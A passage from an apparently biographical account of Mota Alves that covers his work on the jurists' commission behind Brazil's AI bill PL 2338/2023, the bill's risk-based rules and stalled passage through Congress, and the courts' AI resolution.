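Mota Alves accepted that several regulators would share the work of applying the LGPD. He noted that Anatel, the health regulator Anvisa and the Central Bank already applied it in their own sectors, and that the law requires the ANPD to coordinate with them. He thought this legal duty was not enough and that much would depend on the people in charge.

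## What was his part in Brazil's AI bill?

Mota Alves was one of the 18 jurists who drafted what became PL 2338/2023, a bill to give Brazil a general law on artificial intelligence (AI). His role in this bill is better documented than his role in the LGPD, because he held a named seat on the drafting commission and the Senate transcribed its meetings. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024, but nearly two years later the Chamber of Deputies had not voted on it.

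### Why the Senate called in jurists

By early 2022 the Senate had three AI bills before it. PL 5.051/2019 came from Senator Styvenson Valentim and PL 872/2021 from Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo. Deputy Eduardo Bismarck had written the third, PL 21/2020, which the Chamber had already passed. In February Rodrigo Pacheco, the Senate's president, set up a commission of legal experts to draft a single bill that could replace all three.

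The commission first met on 30 March 2022 and had 120 days to finish. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge on the Superior Court of Justice, presided, and Laura Schertel Mendes was the rapporteur. The minutes, Senado Federal's *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), list all 18 members. At least two of them, Bruno Bioni and Danilo Doneda, also sat with Mota Alves on the national data protection council. Miriam Wimmer, who worked at the ANPD, urged her colleagues to protect what the LGPD had already achieved.

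Every member was a jurist, a limitation for a group writing rules about a technology. Juliano Maranhão, a law professor at the University of São Paulo, said the subject was essentially interdisciplinary and expected computer scientists, engineers and social scientists to contribute through public hearings. Bioni noted that two of the work plan's three phases were for listening to people outside the commission.

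Cueva told the meeting that Brazil was no longer hesitating over whether to regulate AI. He thought the difficult choice was how far the law should go beyond general principles, since it was risky to answer questions nobody had yet asked. He found some guidance in the European Union's drafts, which reserved the strictest rules for the most dangerous uses. Doneda was more cautious. He said the main concepts in AI were still unsettled, unlike those behind the Marco Civil and the LGPD when Congress debated them.

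### Helping to run the hearings

Each member had about three minutes to speak at that first meeting. Mota Alves thanked Bismarck for starting the debate and told him he would find supporters on the commission. He also wanted the commission to discuss the state's role, both in supervising AI and in providing incentives to comply.

He argued that the commission also had to consider whether people would follow the law, however well it was drafted. That meant considering public and legal incentives and ways of holding people truly accountable. He did not say which public body should supervise AI or what the penalties should be. A year later, he raised the same concern about compliance with the LGPD, calling for its "effective application".

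His name is also on the document that set up the hearings, *Requerimento nº 001 de 2022* (Alves, 2022). It proposed twelve panels of five speakers each over four days in April and May, and an international seminar on 9 and 10 June. The panels followed the four themes of the work plan: what AI is and how to classify it, its effects, rights and duties, and supervision.

The 60 proposed speakers included employees of Google, Meta and the online retailer Mercado Livre, as well as people from the software and manufacturing lobbies. They also included many academics and people from several digital-rights groups. One panel was entirely about bias and discrimination. Its proposed speakers included Tarcizio Silva, a fellow of the Mozilla Foundation, and Silvio Almeida of the Instituto Luiz Gama. Another panel was to discuss whether Brazil needed an AI regulator.

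The request was less of an achievement than it looks. Mota Alves signed it on 28 April, the day the hearings were due to begin, and wrote that it only put into effect what the commission had already decided when it approved the work plan. He signed the list of speakers but may not have chosen them.

He opened and chaired the session of 29 April, which covered the economic benefits of AI, its use in fields such as policing and industry, and which risks a society should refuse to accept. Chairing a session and signing the request show that he helped to run the hearings, but neither is evidence that he wrote a particular part of the draft.

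### What the commission proposed

The commission overran its 120 days and finished in December 2022. Pacheco introduced its draft in May 2023 as *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023). That October, Schertel Mendes told the Senate's temporary committee on the AI bills that the draft combined two ways of regulating, one based on people's rights and the other on the level of risk (Senado Federal, *5ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, 2023).

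Under the draft, anyone affected by an AI system has the right to know that they are dealing with a machine, to ask for an explanation of a decision, to challenge it if it has significant legal effects, and to have a human take part in it. The draft also protects them against discrimination and misuse of their personal data. For example, a bank customer turned down by a credit-scoring system could ask which criteria it used and dispute the result.

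Under the draft, a supplier must assess its system's risk before putting it on the market. The draft bans uses with "excessive" risk, such as techniques that manipulate people without their awareness in ways that could harm them, and systems that exploit the weaknesses of children or other vulnerable groups. The second tier, "high" risk, includes systems that select job applicants, decide who gets credit or help diagnose patients.

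Suppliers and users of high-risk systems must also keep documentation, test for accuracy and reliability, check their data for bias, make the results explainable and assess the system's impact on people's rights. The authority may move a use from one tier to another after consulting the public.

The rules on liability follow the same tiers. If a high-risk system causes harm, its supplier or operator must pay compensation in proportion to its part in the harm, even without being at fault. For other systems, the law presumes fault, and the supplier or operator has to prove otherwise. Schertel Mendes stressed that responsibility always falls on a person or company, never on the AI system.

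The commission proposed that the federal government name one authority to coordinate the law's application, while existing regulators continued to oversee their own sectors. The authority could fine a company up to R$50 million for each violation, the same maximum as in the LGPD.

The draft therefore contains the state supervision and accountability that Mota Alves had asked the commission to consider. But the commission would very probably have included both without him, because at the first meeting Cueva had also listed accountability among the foundations of any AI law, and the work plan already had a theme on supervision.

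### His case for a detailed law

Mota Alves made his fullest known statement on the bill at the October 2023 hearing, where he spoke after Schertel Mendes. He began by objecting to a "climate of antagonism" between supporters of Bismarck's bill and supporters of the jurists' draft. He said the commission had worked from the text the Chamber had passed and improved it, as happens to bills in any democracy.

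This account makes the two texts sound more alike than they are. The Chamber had passed a short bill, mostly of principles, with none of the jurists' detailed tiers and duties. *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*, a RedeGN opinion article from that year, called the commission's work a new bill. Mota Alves said that both the proposal and the legislative approach had changed.

He thought Brazil no longer had to decide whether to regulate AI, only how. He cited the risks recognized by a wide range of experts, including AI developers, and the Chamber's vote for a law. The vote is weaker evidence than he suggested, because a deputy who supports a few general principles may still oppose binding duties, a new authority and large fines.

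He mainly disagreed with people who wanted the law to contain only principles. He said the jurists' draft already had principles but also needed rules, because Brazilian courts often depart from a statute's wording even when it is perfectly clear. In his view, detailed rules would reduce the "quite dangerous" margin for interpretation that a vague law would leave judges, and would give citizens better means of having the law enforced.

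This argument has some force. The dispute over Article 12 of the Marco Civil, in which he had objected to judges suspending whole online services, was about how broadly to read a few lines. But if judges reinterpret clear texts too, more text will not necessarily restrain them. A detailed law also goes out of date sooner. Senator Marcos Pontes, who opened the hearing, had just warned against a law so restrictive that technology would overtake it the day after publication.

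Mota Alves said the great challenge was to combine legal certainty with enough room for innovation. He also argued that rules help developers, who would otherwise have to guess what counts as a safe system. Without a common standard, he said, each sector would follow its own ethics.

He ended by saying that he had taken part in the LGPD debates as an adviser and still had the documents that different sectors had submitted. He could see how much the technical arguments had improved between one document from 2015 and another from 2018, and he expected the same to happen with AI. He had not claimed a role in the LGPD so directly at the hearings on that law, but an adviser working on the bill would normally have received such documents.

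He said that anyone who claimed to know how to regulate AI was "roundly mistaken". He took no position in the speech on the list of high-risk uses, the liability rules or the choice of regulator, so his support for the bill as a whole does not show what he thought of those parts.

### What the critics wanted

The RedeGN article criticized the jurists for drawing heavily on a model that had itself been criticized. Other critics feared a single powerful AI regulator. Bioni replied at the hearing that a coordinating authority would set minimum standards for every sector, which the sector regulators could then build on. He also denied that detailed rules conflicted with principles, arguing that a ban on discrimination achieves little unless people can obtain an explanation and companies have to assess the effects of their systems.

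Senator Eduardo Gomes, the committee's rapporteur, complained that he had heard many warnings about the draft but no specific proposals to change it. He said one critic had spent five minutes telling him what was wrong with the report but could not suggest a solution. Gomes asked the jurists to stay involved until the other hearings were over so that they could respond to particular objections.

Maranhão, who had helped write the draft, did raise the specific problem that generative AI had changed the market since the commission began its work. A few firms now spent hundreds of millions of dollars on large general models that other companies adapted, whereas before, many firms had each built a specialised system. He asked whether Brazil wanted only to use these models or also to build them. He thought it could lead in models for Portuguese, and that the law had to encourage the necessary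 investment.

Civil society groups argued the other side. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital-rights organisations, argued in its *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023) that developers had to build transparency and diversity into AI from the design stage, or it would worsen existing racism and discrimination. The coalition also saw regulation as a way to promote innovation and improve public services.

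Facial recognition was one example of what these groups feared. Schertel Mendes cited a survey by the researcher Pablo Nunes in which 90% of the people arrested in Brazil through facial recognition were Black. The jurists' draft allowed the police to use it in public places only with a specific federal law and a judge's authorisation. In May 2024 Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024), together with a campaign against facial recognition and several criminal-justice groups, sent Gomes objections to his revised text. Mota Alves had spoken directly after Schertel Mendes but had not discussed the technology in his speech.

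### From the Senate to the Chamber

Gomes presented that revised text in April 2024. Business groups gained influence as the vote approached. According to an opinion piece in Brasil de Fato, companies had been working to block or weaken the bill, and the government had moved away from stricter rules once its economic and industry ministries joined the talks.

The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024, after a deal between the parties and nearly 200 amendments, as Brasil de Fato (2024) reported. The approved text kept the classification by risk and gave the ANPD the job of coordinating supervision, which the jurists had left for the government to assign. Senators were still proposing changes on the day of the vote. The Senado Federal record of the bill shows new amendments from Damares Alves and Mecias de Jesus, and a request from party leaders for another debate.

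In 2023 Mota Alves described the legislative process as very advanced because the Senate was revising a text that the Chamber had already approved. That would have been true if the Senate had amended Bismarck's bill, since the Chamber would then only have had to accept or reject the changes. Instead, the Senate passed Pacheco's bill, which the Chamber had to examine from the beginning. If the Chamber changes it, the bill will return to the Senate.

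The Chamber gave the bill to a special committee, with Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. Its work plan, *Plano de Trabalho* (Comissão Especial do PL 2338/2023, 2025), scheduled hearings from June to September 2025. The first was to cover the definition of AI and possible models of regulation. The jurists had opened their own hearings with the same subjects three years earlier.

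The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, hoped for a committee vote by 9 June 2026 and a full-house vote by the end of the month, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). On 9 June he ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro had not finished his report, other business was blocking the agenda, and the Chamber needed to talk to the Senate first, according to Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026).

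In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections. By the start of October, the Chamber had attached 37 other proposals to the bill, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

The elections passed without a vote on the bill. On 23 November Leitão (2026), in *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, described the bill as stalled and blamed a group of deputies aligned with the large technology companies. In his account, they planned to delay the vote for as long as possible and then remove the bill's substance, leaving risk levels and copyright for later regulation. Leitão is a columnist, and most of his examples concern a separate bill on competition between digital platforms.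 Motta's reasons in June were procedural, but the two explanations are compatible because lobbying can also slow a rapporteur's report.

### AI in the courts

Mota Alves has also worked on AI rules that took effect. In November 2023, a month after his speech to the Senate committee, the National Council of Justice (CNJ) named him to a working group on AI in the courts. The CNJ oversees the judiciary's administration and can make rules for most Brazilian courts without waiting for Congress.

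The group's work led to CNJ Resolution 615 of March 2025, which replaced a 2020 resolution. Judges may use generative AI to help with research and drafting, but they must check the output and remain fully responsible for their decisions. The resolution classifies the courts' AI systems as high or low risk. It bans some uses, including predicting from someone's personality or behaviour whether they will commit a crime.

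The CNJ resolution takes an approach close to that of the jurists' draft, with risk levels, banned uses and human review. Mota Alves worked on both texts as one member of a larger group, and the CNJ issued the resolution as its own. The resolution is much narrower than PL 2338. It binds courts and their staff but places no general duties on the companies, banks and police forces that the AI bill would cover.
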